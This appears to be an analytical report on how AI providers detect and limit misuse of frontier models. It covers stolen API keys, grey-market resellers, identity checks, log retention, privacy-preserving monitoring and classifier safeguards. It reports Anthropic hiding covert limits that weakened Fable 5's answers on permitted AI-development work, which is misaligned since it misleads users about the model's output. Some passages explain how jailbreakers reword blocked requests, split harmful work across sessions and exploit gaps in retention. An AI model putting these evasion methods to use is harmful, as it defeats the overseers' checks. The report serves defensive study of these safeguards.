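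Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes one group that breaks into companies and another that pools the stolen access and resells it through a service Google calls an LLM Mixer. A Mixer called Jet Night sold an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, supposedly with access to the most advanced models. Comparable legitimate subscriptions cost between $100 and $250, so Google believes the service could profit only by using stolen keys. One of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

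The security firm CrowdStrike recorded a similar burst of nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, according to Shivam (2026) in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*. Jamie Collier, an adviser in Google's threat intelligence group, told journalists in Warsaw that his team had seen only a few such incidents at the start of the year. Infor.pl also reports that Google found average prices for AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in 2026. Higher prices suggest growing demand, although better security could also raise them by making accounts harder to steal.

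The victim's bill often exposes the theft. Jet Night announced several outages to its customers, probably because victims had discovered the break-ins and cancelled their keys. But a bill can arrive long after the thief has got what he wanted. Intruders can also get access to a model through a company that doesn't use it. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victims' AI services were off until the intruders switched them on.

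Customers can limit the damage from a stolen key by capping its spending and restricting it to known internet addresses, which OpenAI does by default for GPT-6 Cyber. The address restriction blocks a key copied to an outside machine, but an intruder inside the customer's network might still be able to use it. Okta recommends replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire quickly.

These reports mostly measure stolen money, so they don't show how much of the stolen access was used for serious harm. Kirk notes that when criminals use stolen access in an attack, investigators have much more trouble tracing the attack to its source.

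### Resellers and regional bans

Resellers can get access to models without stealing accounts. Poison Claude, a service Okta investigated for its August study, sold access to Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models for 5% to 15% of the official price per token, paid in cryptocurrency. The service explained its method on its website. It collected accounts with free introductory credit, such as the $100 that AWS offered new customers, and sent each buyer's request through one of them.

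A configuration mistake revealed that the service had 881 users, 872 of them active. The Hacker News reports nearly 970 users for a second service, Ecomagent, which claimed to use credits meant for start-ups. Both businesses are small, but Okta found more than half a dozen advertisements for such services and believes these represent a fraction of the market.

Resale is harder to catch than theft in one respect, because no account holder receives an unexpectedly large bill. One seller told Okta that accounts created for resale were better than hacked ones, which are more likely to get shut down. The seller had a history of defrauding customers, but the reasoning is sound. Bans may have little effect. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, describes discounts of up to 97% and sellers who promise a free replacement if a provider closes the account. One person's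 requests may be spread over many accounts, or mixed with other people's in a single account.

Such services also weaken regional bans. Providers don't offer the leading American models in China, partly for national security reasons, and China bans or blocks some of them. In September 2025 Anthropic tightened its rules on subsidiaries that offered its services in unsupported regions. Chinese-language resellers, known as transfer or relay stations, still advertise access, and Okta thinks they are more numerous and growing faster than the English-language services.

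Okta considers it "highly probable" that users in China are circumventing regional restrictions. Its own evidence is indirect, since it found that many sign-ups at the AI video service used a Chinese email provider and connection-masking services popular in China. The open advertising is more persuasive. Okta puts typical grey-market discounts at 70% to 90%. If Chinese buyers get similar discounts, people excluded by a regional ban may pay less than legitimate customers elsewhere.

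Resellers don't always supply the model they advertise. *KBF* (2026) introduces a test that identifies a model by the facts it can and cannot reliably recall. Of the 28 resale services tested, seven did not match the model they advertised, and the mismatches were concentrated among those selling premium Claude models. The other 21 showed no statistical mismatch, so many buyers probably do get the model they pay for.

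Most of the documented resale, however, involves general models. Neither Poison Claude nor Ecomagent advertised Fable or Mythos. In a September report on misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that only one case involved those models, and that it was a case of illicit distillation (training another model on their outputs). Distillation can also rely on large numbers of accounts. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced one campaign in July to more than 4,000. Anthropic chose notable cases and could report only misuse it had detected, but the cases suggest that resale has so far weakened control over general models much more than over those restricted to vetted users.

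### A way in through a supplier

At least one restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, reportedly reached outsiders by another route. Within three weeks of its announcement, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group had been using the model since its release. One member was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and the group had used information from an earlier leak to guess where the model was located. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

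Anthropic confirmed less than this. A spokesperson said the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", in a statement also quoted in eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. If Bloomberg's account is right, stricter vetting of customers would not have helped, because the group got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers. A provider that restricts a model therefore has to be as careful with its contractors as with its customers.

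### OpenAI's rule for intermediaries

OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) made customers responsible for everything their end users did and barred them from reselling or leasing access to their accounts. But OpenAI did not necessarily learn who those end users were. In November 2022, it had also stopped requiring developers to register their applications and switched to monitoring for violations.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) bring back advance review for services that let third parties directly access its models. From 20 November 2026, these services need OpenAI's approval. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that they include model routers and AI gateways, which pass requests from many customers to models made by different companies. Approved services must investigate and act on suspected misuse, and their safeguards must meet OpenAI's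 standards.

The rule exempts applications that use an OpenAI model only to power their own features. The exemption is understandable, since reviewing every such application would bring back the work that OpenAI gave up in 2022, but it leaves out many end users. A travel company's booking assistant that answers only questions about flights could claim it, and so could a general writing assistant that lets people type almost anything, even though the writing assistant's users have something close to direct access to the model. OpenAI's other policies still apply to both companies.

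The published policy also doesn't specify whether approved services must verify their users' identities. If they only have to investigate suspicious requests, OpenAI may know a good deal about the routing service but very little about its users.

Services like Poison Claude are unlikely to apply for approval. The rule gives OpenAI clear grounds to close an unapproved reseller's accounts, but OpenAI still has to find those accounts. Anthropic faces the same difficulty with new rules that take effect on 12 November. According to *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026), the rules ban reselling subscriptions through proxies, using stolen or fictitious payment details, and misrepresenting the end users of a product built on Anthropic's models. They also cover customers who reach Claude through cloud platforms and authorised resellers.

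### Customer checks in banking and cloud computing

IT Brew's other analyst, Sean McHale of the consultancy West Monroe, compared OpenAI's verification to the know-your-customer checks that cryptocurrency businesses use against money laundering. These checks began in finance, where the law requires banks to verify their customers' identities. AI providers have mostly introduced theirs voluntarily, so they can set their own standards and change them at will.

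Several researchers want to extend legal duties of this kind to companies that rent out computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud companies verify customers' identities, ask what AI projects they are planning and record their use of computing power. The companies would have to refuse unverified customers who wanted more than a set amount of computing power, and regulators would inspect the companies' records. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites an earlier proposal by Egan and Heim that the US government require such checks for advanced AI development.

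In September 2026, Ansari still treated these checks as proposals. He compared the EU AI Act, which is in force, with US Executive Order 14110, which has been revoked, and the UK's code of practice, which is not legally binding. All three set thresholds for the computing used to train a model, but none of those thresholds creates duties about how the finished model is used.

The US government has sometimes intervened directly. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to limit the early release of GPT-5.6. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reports that the government also blocked foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced systems. However, an ordinary account doesn't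 establish its user's nationality. Case-by-case approval can work for a preview with a few customers, but it would be hard to sustain for a product with millions.

Checks on cloud customers are harder to apply to API users. A company that trains a large model is usually easy to identify and rents a great deal of computing for a long time, but API requests are small, very numerous and often generated by software. Ansari considers many of the technical tools for overseeing these requests ready for use, but only where the company serving the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capabilities. A provider can check a customer's identity when they open an account, but it can't as easily connect each later request to that identity.

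Formal checks can also miss a customer who has prepared for them. Exporters of AI chips screen buyers against government lists of sanctioned and restricted organisations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) warns that automated screening with incomplete data may miss buyers who hide behind complex corporate structures. Similarly, a front company with valid registration papers might pass an AI provider's business check.

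### What identification costs users

Strict identification reduces privacy more for AI than for many other services. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and legal troubles, so a history of requests linked to a passport can be very revealing. Identification may also involve another company, such as Persona, which handles the documents. Ansari cites work by Bernabei and colleagues on the privacy problems of overseeing computing, and argues that these problems are worse when monitoring individual requests than when monitoring training runs.

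Some people can't pass the checks. OpenAI rejects expired documents, photocopies and digital ID cards, and accepts documents only from supported countries and territories. It accepts residence permits and employment authorisation cards, which helps some migrants, but refugees who have lost their papers may have no document to submit. People who fail organisation verification can keep the access they already have. But OpenAI sometimes also asks ordinary users for identification, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions.

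Others have documents but have good reasons not to show them. A journalist in an authoritarian country, or an employee who wants to know whether his employer is breaking the law, may not want any company to connect their name to their questions. Okta lists anonymity, along with cost and access, among the reasons people buy from unofficial sellers. Those sellers can read every request that passes through their systems, and may leak or sell what they read. If identity checks push a cautious user towards such a seller, she has less privacy and the provider no longer knows who she is.

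For ordinary models, universal document checks seem hard to justify. They would burden millions of honest people, while resellers would continue to offer the same models to anyone with cryptocurrency. Okta recommends a milder measure: providers should require passkeys at sign-up, which would make mass registration by bots expensive without requiring anyone to show a passport. Okta has an interest in recommending passkeys because it sells passkey systems, but it reports that it has not yet seen a passkey in any sign-up fraud it tracks.

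Document checks are much easier to justify for a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws than for a general model. Far fewer people need such a model, one malicious user could do far more damage with it, and people who prefer to stay anonymous can still use a general model. The provider still has to check more than documents, since the person who passed the check may not be the one sending the requests.

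## What the provider records about use

Everything a user sends to the model passes through the provider's systems, even when the provider does not know who the user is. The third premise of the containment argument is that misuse leaves traces in those systems and that the provider can recognise them. Whether it can do so depends largely on what it records and how long it keeps the records.

### What a request leaves behind

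Suppose an engineer asks a model to look for flaws in a web server. Her program sends the request with her company's API key. The model may answer with a tool call, which is an instruction for her program to run other software, such as a scanner, and send back the result. The provider can record all these messages and the circumstances in which they arrived.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
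|---|---|
| Prompts, uploaded files and answers | What did the user want, and what did they get? |
| Tool calls and their results | What did the model do beyond writing text? |
| Account and API key | Which customer is responsible? |
| Network address | Has someone started using the key from a new place? |
| Time | Do several accounts act in step? |
| Number and size of requests | Has use suddenly jumped? |
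| Classifier scores | What did the automated checks suspect at the time? |

The prompts, files, answers and tool results are the content, and the rest is metadata. Metadata alone often reveals a stolen key, because the thief sends far more requests than usual or uses an unfamiliar address. It is much less useful for judging dual-use work. An engineer testing her own server and an intruder testing somebody else's may send similar numbers of requests at similar hours, and a classifier may score them alike, though the content might show which of them has permission.

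OpenAI keeps what it calls abuse monitoring logs, which can hold prompts, responses and classifier results. It separately stores data that some features need, such as saved conversations, which it keeps until the customer deletes them. A time limit on the abuse logs therefore doesn't apply to all the data the company holds.

### Why the content has to last

A classifier can read each request as it arrives without storing anything, but some attacks become visible only when several requests are read together. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* repeats an example in which a user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either question alone could come from a student or a security team.

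Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. The series shows what the user is doing far more clearly than any single attempt. Larger operations can be more spread out, across both agents and sessions. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, describes one that targeted roughly 50 organisations. The attackers divided the tasks among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

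A provider that keeps only classifier scores may be unable to find earlier uses of a misuse technique it learns about later. Each score covers only what the classifier was built to detect when it ran, so old scores may not show whether anyone used the new technique. If the provider has also stored the prompts, it can search them for earlier uses.

None of this determines how long the provider should keep the content. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic argues for "a meaningful period of time" but doesn't show that it has to be 30 days. The figure looks more like a convention than the result of a calculation, since it predates the models Anthropic now applies it to. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds a more private option to ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI kept conversations for up to 30 days to investigate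 misuse even when users had chosen not to save them. Under a 30-day limit, an investigator who starts in the sixth week of misuse will usually find that the first week's evidence has been deleted.

### Terms for ordinary and high-risk models

OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs the logs to protect its services or other people. Approved customers can have their content left out of these logs. The best-known way is zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the provider does not keep the customer's requests or the model's answers. Customers whose content is left out become responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's policies.

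OpenAI offers zero data retention (ZDR) to eligible customers even for its most advanced models. However, under a control called Safety Retention, it can exclude a model from ZDR for a particular customer to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read that content. OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing, which is fair to a legitimate customer such as a hospital but also alerts anyone misusing the model.

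Anthropic's retention rules depend on the model. Since June 2026 it has designated its riskiest models as Covered Models, and its *Covered Models* page lists every version of Fable and Mythos from 5 to 5.2. By default, Anthropic keeps these models' prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Its other models stay under each customer's existing agreement, which may include zero data retention (ZDR). The change did not affect consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept those conversations.

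The list doesn't follow measured ability exactly. No Opus model is on it, but in Anthropic's results for CVE Rediscovery, a cybersecurity test, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1, which is on the list, scored 78.3%. Most customers use Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on, which lowers the risk, but the same is true of Fable, which is on the list.

### Zero data retention

A hospital may want a model to summarise patient records, and a bank may want help with an unannounced merger. Such organisations often work under strict rules about who may see this material. If Anthropic stored a copy, it would become another company trusted with their data. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the organisations would then have to notify all their customers and update contracts.

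Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider still processes each request and can block it. It also records the account, time and volume, but it doesn't keep the text of the request or the answer after responding. Suppose an intruder steals the API key of a hospital that uses ZDR and plans an attack with it, one ordinary-looking question at a time. If a jump in volume reveals the theft, the provider can cancel the key but can't tell the hospital or the police what he was working on. If he keeps the volume normal, the provider may never notice him.

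Anthropic says it has seen misuse through stolen enterprise credentials, so an honest customer's account can still be misused. A key to a zero-data-retention (ZDR) account may be worth more to a thief than an ordinary key, because the provider keeps less evidence against him.

OpenAI makes one general exception to zero data retention (ZDR). It keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material and has staff check them, because the law requires the company to report apparent cases.

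Anthropic expected complaints when it stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its riskiest models. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes a prediction in a company report of "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised that ZDR would continue. Less than a month later, Anthropic announced a replacement for its policy and offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable until the replacement was ready.

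Anthropic made a similar concession for Mythos 5.2. Eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already had zero data retention could keep it until the new system became available. Some users with access to the most dangerous capabilities therefore left no stored content for Anthropic to examine. They had passed vetting, but vetting does little to prevent misuse of a stolen key. If retaining content for 30 days is as important to detection as Anthropic has argued, these exceptions carried a real risk. Competition seems to have influenced the decision to accept it.

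### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which Anthropic opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November 2026. The customer stores the content, and Anthropic's monitoring software examines it there.

After the model answers, the system writes an encrypted record to the customer's own cloud account and promptly deletes temporary copies. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that this record can include the model's reasoning as well as the prompts and answers. The customer holds the encryption keys, decides who has access and keeps the audit logs, but must retain the content for 30 days.

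Software then examines many records together for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. Metz describes "occasional 15-minute scans". When the software finds something suspicious, it creates a Safety Case, which lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the conversations involved. The customer's security team investigates and reports back. Anthropic also receives an alert, but cannot read the prompts or answers.

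The beta works on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, with support planned for Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for running AI models. Exame reports that, on Anthropic's platform, EFS covers requests sent through the main interface for conversations but does not automatically cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. The gap in covering managed agents matters because Anthropic wanted this monitoring partly to catch agents that act destructively on their own.

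EFS restores much of the evidence that ZDR removes. It should work best against stolen keys, since the hospital wants to catch the thief as much as Anthropic does. But someone at the hospital has to answer the alerts. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks, but a small clinic may have nobody to do this work. Exame reports that the customer's staff cannot read the stored records directly, so investigators may need the customer's own copy of a conversation to understand an alert.

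The system is weaker when the customer itself misuses the model. A dishonest company would receive the alert about its own use and could report that nothing was wrong. Anthropic could still close the account, but it could not read the conversations to check the company's report.

EFS may also make it harder to connect attacks on different customers. Anthropic originally justified retention partly by the need to compare activity across accounts. If an attacker uses API keys stolen from fifty companies, the content is in fifty places under fifty sets of encryption keys. Anthropic might still connect the cases through metadata, but this would be harder than comparing the prompts.

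### OpenAI's private processing

OpenAI's answer, Private Safety Processing, is similar. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, while the content stays in the customer's storage or in OpenAI's storage under keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI sees the category and severity of an alert and decides whether to act. A customer who wants to appeal can share the content. OpenAI started introducing the system in September, but *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) reports that only a small group of companies has it and that OpenAI has given no date for a wider launch.

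In November OpenAI also began a closed test of Private Inference. It uses confidential computing, which processes data in an isolated part of the hardware, so that OpenAI couldn't read a prompt even while the model was working on it. Any misuse check that needs the prompt would then have to run inside that isolated hardware too.

Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that such technology gives customers stronger guarantees than a written policy does. One component is remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software a distant machine is running. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates as remaining difficulties. Updates are difficult because providers need to change their detection software as attackers change their methods, and customers then have to verify each change.

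| Arrangement | Who stores the content | Can the provider's staff read it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | OpenAI, for up to 30 days | Possibly |
| OpenAI with ZDR | Not OpenAI | No, except flagged images |
| OpenAI with ZDR and Private Safety Processing | The customer | Only what the customer shares, and flagged images |
| OpenAI with Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged content | Yes |
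| Anthropic's Covered Models, default | Anthropic or the cloud company, for at least 30 days | A few approved reviewers, for example after a flag |
| Anthropic's Covered Models with EFS | The customer, for 30 days | No |

### Models sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Many companies buy access to a model from the cloud provider they already use. Anthropic's retention rule applies on every platform that sells a Covered Model, but the records don't always go to Anthropic. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, the retained data stays in Amazon's cloud. With Google's Agent Platform, it stays in Google's. Amazon customers can also choose Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the data itself.

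On Microsoft Foundry, customers set retention separately for each Azure subscription, so a customer whose subscription has zero data retention (ZDR) must create another subscription to use a Covered Model.

Metz reports that under EFS, the cloud company runs Anthropic's monitoring software. The customer holds the evidence and investigates. This division protects privacy because no single company needs to have everything, but it could slow an urgent investigation that needs help from all three. Anthropic requires EFS for Bedrock customers who want to join the Cyber Verification Program.

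Cloud companies could also do more monitoring of their own. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider a system that saves and inspects particular logs only when a highly precise classifier detects a specific kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. Companies could also watch for unusual use of computing power, since an AI search for software flaws can use a lot of it. Goemans and colleagues think these signals are most promising together. A suspicious request during a spike in computing might justify opening certain logs, unless the activity fits a verified user's legitimate work.

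Several of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells cloud computing. The group doubts that misuse will always need enough computing to stand out, and questions whether monitoring on this scale would be legal or commercially viable. Monitoring would be even harder when customers rent hardware and run their own model, because the cloud company then doesn't handle the prompts as a service.

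### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Before introducing these systems, Anthropic had tried a different way to learn from private conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that works in stages to report how people use a model without analysts having to read the conversations.

1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short summary of features such as its topic, with instructions to leave out personal details.
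2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers, and sorts them into clusters.
3. A language model writes a title and description for each cluster, again leaving out private information.
4. The system discards clusters that come from too few people or conversations, and a further automated check looks for private details in the rest.
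5. Analysts browse the remaining clusters, from broad subjects down to narrower ones.

The method can reveal abuse that no single conversation would show. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts generating spam to manipulate search engines. The individual conversations looked harmless, but many accounts were using prompts with a similar structure. For safety work like this, Anthropic allowed a few authorised staff to trace a cluster back to accounts.

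The fourth stage protects someone with an unusual medical problem, whose conversation might otherwise form a recognisable cluster, but it would also hide a lone attacker with an unusual plan. Clio is therefore better suited to finding common or coordinated abuse than one dangerous person. EFS and Private Safety Processing also keep content from the provider's staff, but they can raise an alert about a single customer. Clio can only analyse conversations that still exist when it runs, and Anthropic excluded organisations with ZDR agreements from it.

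### The privacy objection

The stored content can include companies' trade secrets and people's private troubles. A careless employee could read it, a thief could steal it, and a court or government could demand it. Deleting the content after 30 days limits the damage but does not prevent it.

In May 2025 a US judge overrode one such deletion policy, ordering OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. The order showed how little control users have over records once they exist, since it covered people who had done nothing to cause it. OpenAI said API customers with ZDR were not affected because it had not stored their conversations. The requirement to keep new conversations ended that September.

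Providers reply that they restrict who can see retained conversations. By default, no Anthropic employee can read those from a Covered Model. A small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records every access. Anthropic and OpenAI also say they don't train on business customers' data without permission. These are sensible limits on the companies' own staff, but they offer little protection against a legal order.

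Encryption can offer more protection, depending on who holds the key. Under its Private Retention option, OpenAI stores encrypted content and excludes it from human review "unless required by applicable law". This implies that OpenAI could open the records if a court ordered it to. If the customer holds the key, OpenAI has no copy, so a government would normally have to approach the customer, who would then know about the demand and could contest it.

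Keeping human readers away answers only part of the objection. Software that searches for attack planning could later search for political dissent if a government ordered the change or the provider chose to make it. Customers would need some way to verify what the software looks for, but that information would also help attackers.

Some temporary retention seems justified for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws, and it is better for the customer to store the records if it can handle the alerts. As with document checks, the case is much weaker for ordinary models. At present, the strongest protections go to large organisations. A hospital can discuss a patient's symptoms with Fable and keep the records under its own keys, but if the patient asks Fable about the same symptoms from a personal account, Anthropic keeps the conversation.

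Better privacy can also make mistakes harder to correct. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details about how Private Safety Processing would handle false positives. Since OpenAI's staff can't read the flagged content, they may have to decide whether to restrict an account based on little more than a category and a severity rating. The customer can appeal by sharing the conversation, but a hospital that isn't allowed to show patient records to outsiders could find it hard to prove that a request was harmless.

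## Screening requests and answers as they happen

Records let a provider find misuse after it has happened. To keep a harmful answer from reaching the user, the provider has to judge each request in seconds, usually without a human reading it. It can screen requests this way even for a customer with zero data retention (ZDR).

### One request and its checks

Suppose the engineer testing her web server asks Claude Fable to find a flaw in the server's code and write an exploit for it.

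One safeguard is already inside the model. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, so Fable may answer that it won't help. People can often get round this training with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. Providers therefore add classifiers, which are separate from the model and can stop an answer that the model was willing to give. In a typical arrangement, the request goes through these steps:

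1. An input classifier scores the request for signs of harm.
2. If the score is low enough, the model starts to answer, or declines because of its training.
3. An output classifier scores the answer while the model is writing it, and can stop it partway.
4. The provider's software delivers the answer, blocks it, or sends the request to a less capable model as a fallback.

The engineer may not know what triggered a block. Anthropic says the classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so the cause can be text she never typed.

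When a request is blocked, the API returns a normal response marked as a refusal. *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, says a program can ask Anthropic to retry the request automatically on other models in a set order. This works only on Anthropic's own API, so customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft have to arrange the retry themselves.

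Falling back to an older model makes sense because Fable is dangerous mainly for what it can do beyond older models. An older model's answer gives an attacker little he couldn't get elsewhere, and it is more useful to an honest user than a refusal. But the switch can remain in effect after the request that caused it. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (2026) reports that in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a session flagged for cybersecurity stays on Opus 4.8 until the user changes it back.

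A visible fallback also shows attackers that the classifier has caught them, and they can reword the request until it gets through. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it hid one set of limits, on requests for help developing advanced language models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic then made these limits visible too. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the company's explanation that hidden safeguards can be narrower and produce very few false positives, while visible ones have to withstand probing. Anthropic called its decision to hide the limits "the wrong tradeoff". It was right to reverse that decision, because a researcher who doesn't know that a safeguard has weakened an answer may draw false conclusions from it.

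### From written rules to a classifier

A smaller model trained only to spot dangerous requests costs less and is easier to correct than a general model asked to judge each request. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds one of these smaller models.

The process starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the rules block content such as how to acquire and purify restricted chemicals, and allow content such as explanations of school chemistry and lists of common medicines. The rules on what to allow are equally important, because without them a classifier may learn to block anything that mentions chemicals.

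A language model without safety training writes thousands of requests and answers, some that the developers' rules allow and some that they forbid. Software varies these examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. The developers add a large amount of ordinary harmless text and train the classifier to distinguish allowed content from forbidden content. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

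Screening outputs is harder than screening inputs because users see an answer as the model writes it. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The classifier must also be connected correctly to the rest of the system. In one test, a software bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

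### How well the classifiers work

In the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively participated. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. Universal jailbreaks are especially worrying because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice may need help with most of them.

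In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of trying, nobody got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, with a longer list of harmless topics and new thresholds, to block information about chemical weapons. They tested it on automatically generated attacks of kinds it had not been trained on. The guarded model blocked 95% of them, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. This version was much better for users than the prototype, but the paid attackers had worked on the prototype, so neither version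 had been shown both to resist human attackers and to keep refusals low.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported a more complete test in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They had found ways past the older design, whose output classifier saw the answer without the request, because some answers look harmless until you know the question. Their "exchange classifier" judges the request and answer together, but it needed 50% more compute.

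Screening in two stages takes less compute. A lightweight classifier checks every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because they only lead to a second check.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a small calculation on numbers that the main model already produces while it writes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combined the probe's score, weighted at 55%, with the separate classifier's score, weighted at 45%.

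| Design | Serious flaws found, and attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

An attack counted as a serious flaw if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic measured the refusal rate by running the system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

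The saving in computing is the clearest result. Testers found one, two and five flaws in the three newer designs, which is too few to rank their robustness, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rate from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement can't come from the new design.

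Even a successful jailbreak may make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two ways of disguising requests and answers on Claude Opus 4. Its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. They expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Tests by outsiders

Specialists do better against classifiers than people who join open contests. Nobody in Anthropic's paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage classifier system. Expert testers outside the programme did, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

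The results for Fable 5 look similar so far. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that over 1,000 hours of paid attacks by outsiders produced no universal jailbreak. One outside partner tried single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable complied with none of them. But the UK's AI Security Institute "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief first test.

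The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, also tested Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's own account, from a post announcing the model's return after the government had restricted it.

Together, the tests suggest that breaking the classifiers now takes more time and resources but remains possible. Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to prevent completely, and aims to make them difficult enough that it can notice and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Classifiers that judge one exchange at a time also have trouble detecting harmful work that a user splits into harmless-looking parts.

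### The safety margin

A classifier scores each request, and the system blocks those that reach a threshold set by the provider. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. To hold disruption to users at a fixed level, Cunningham and colleagues set most of their thresholds so that the classifiers flagged 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then measured how many attacks got through.

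For Fable 5, Anthropic put robustness ahead of avoiding false positives and deliberately blocked many requests that it thought were probably harmless. It calls this zone of overblocking a safety margin. The margin catches harmful requests that look slightly safer than usual. It also means that a weak jailbreak may unlock only requests within the margin, where the answers are of little use to an attacker. Anthropic says the bypass that Amazon researchers reported in June reached only this margin.

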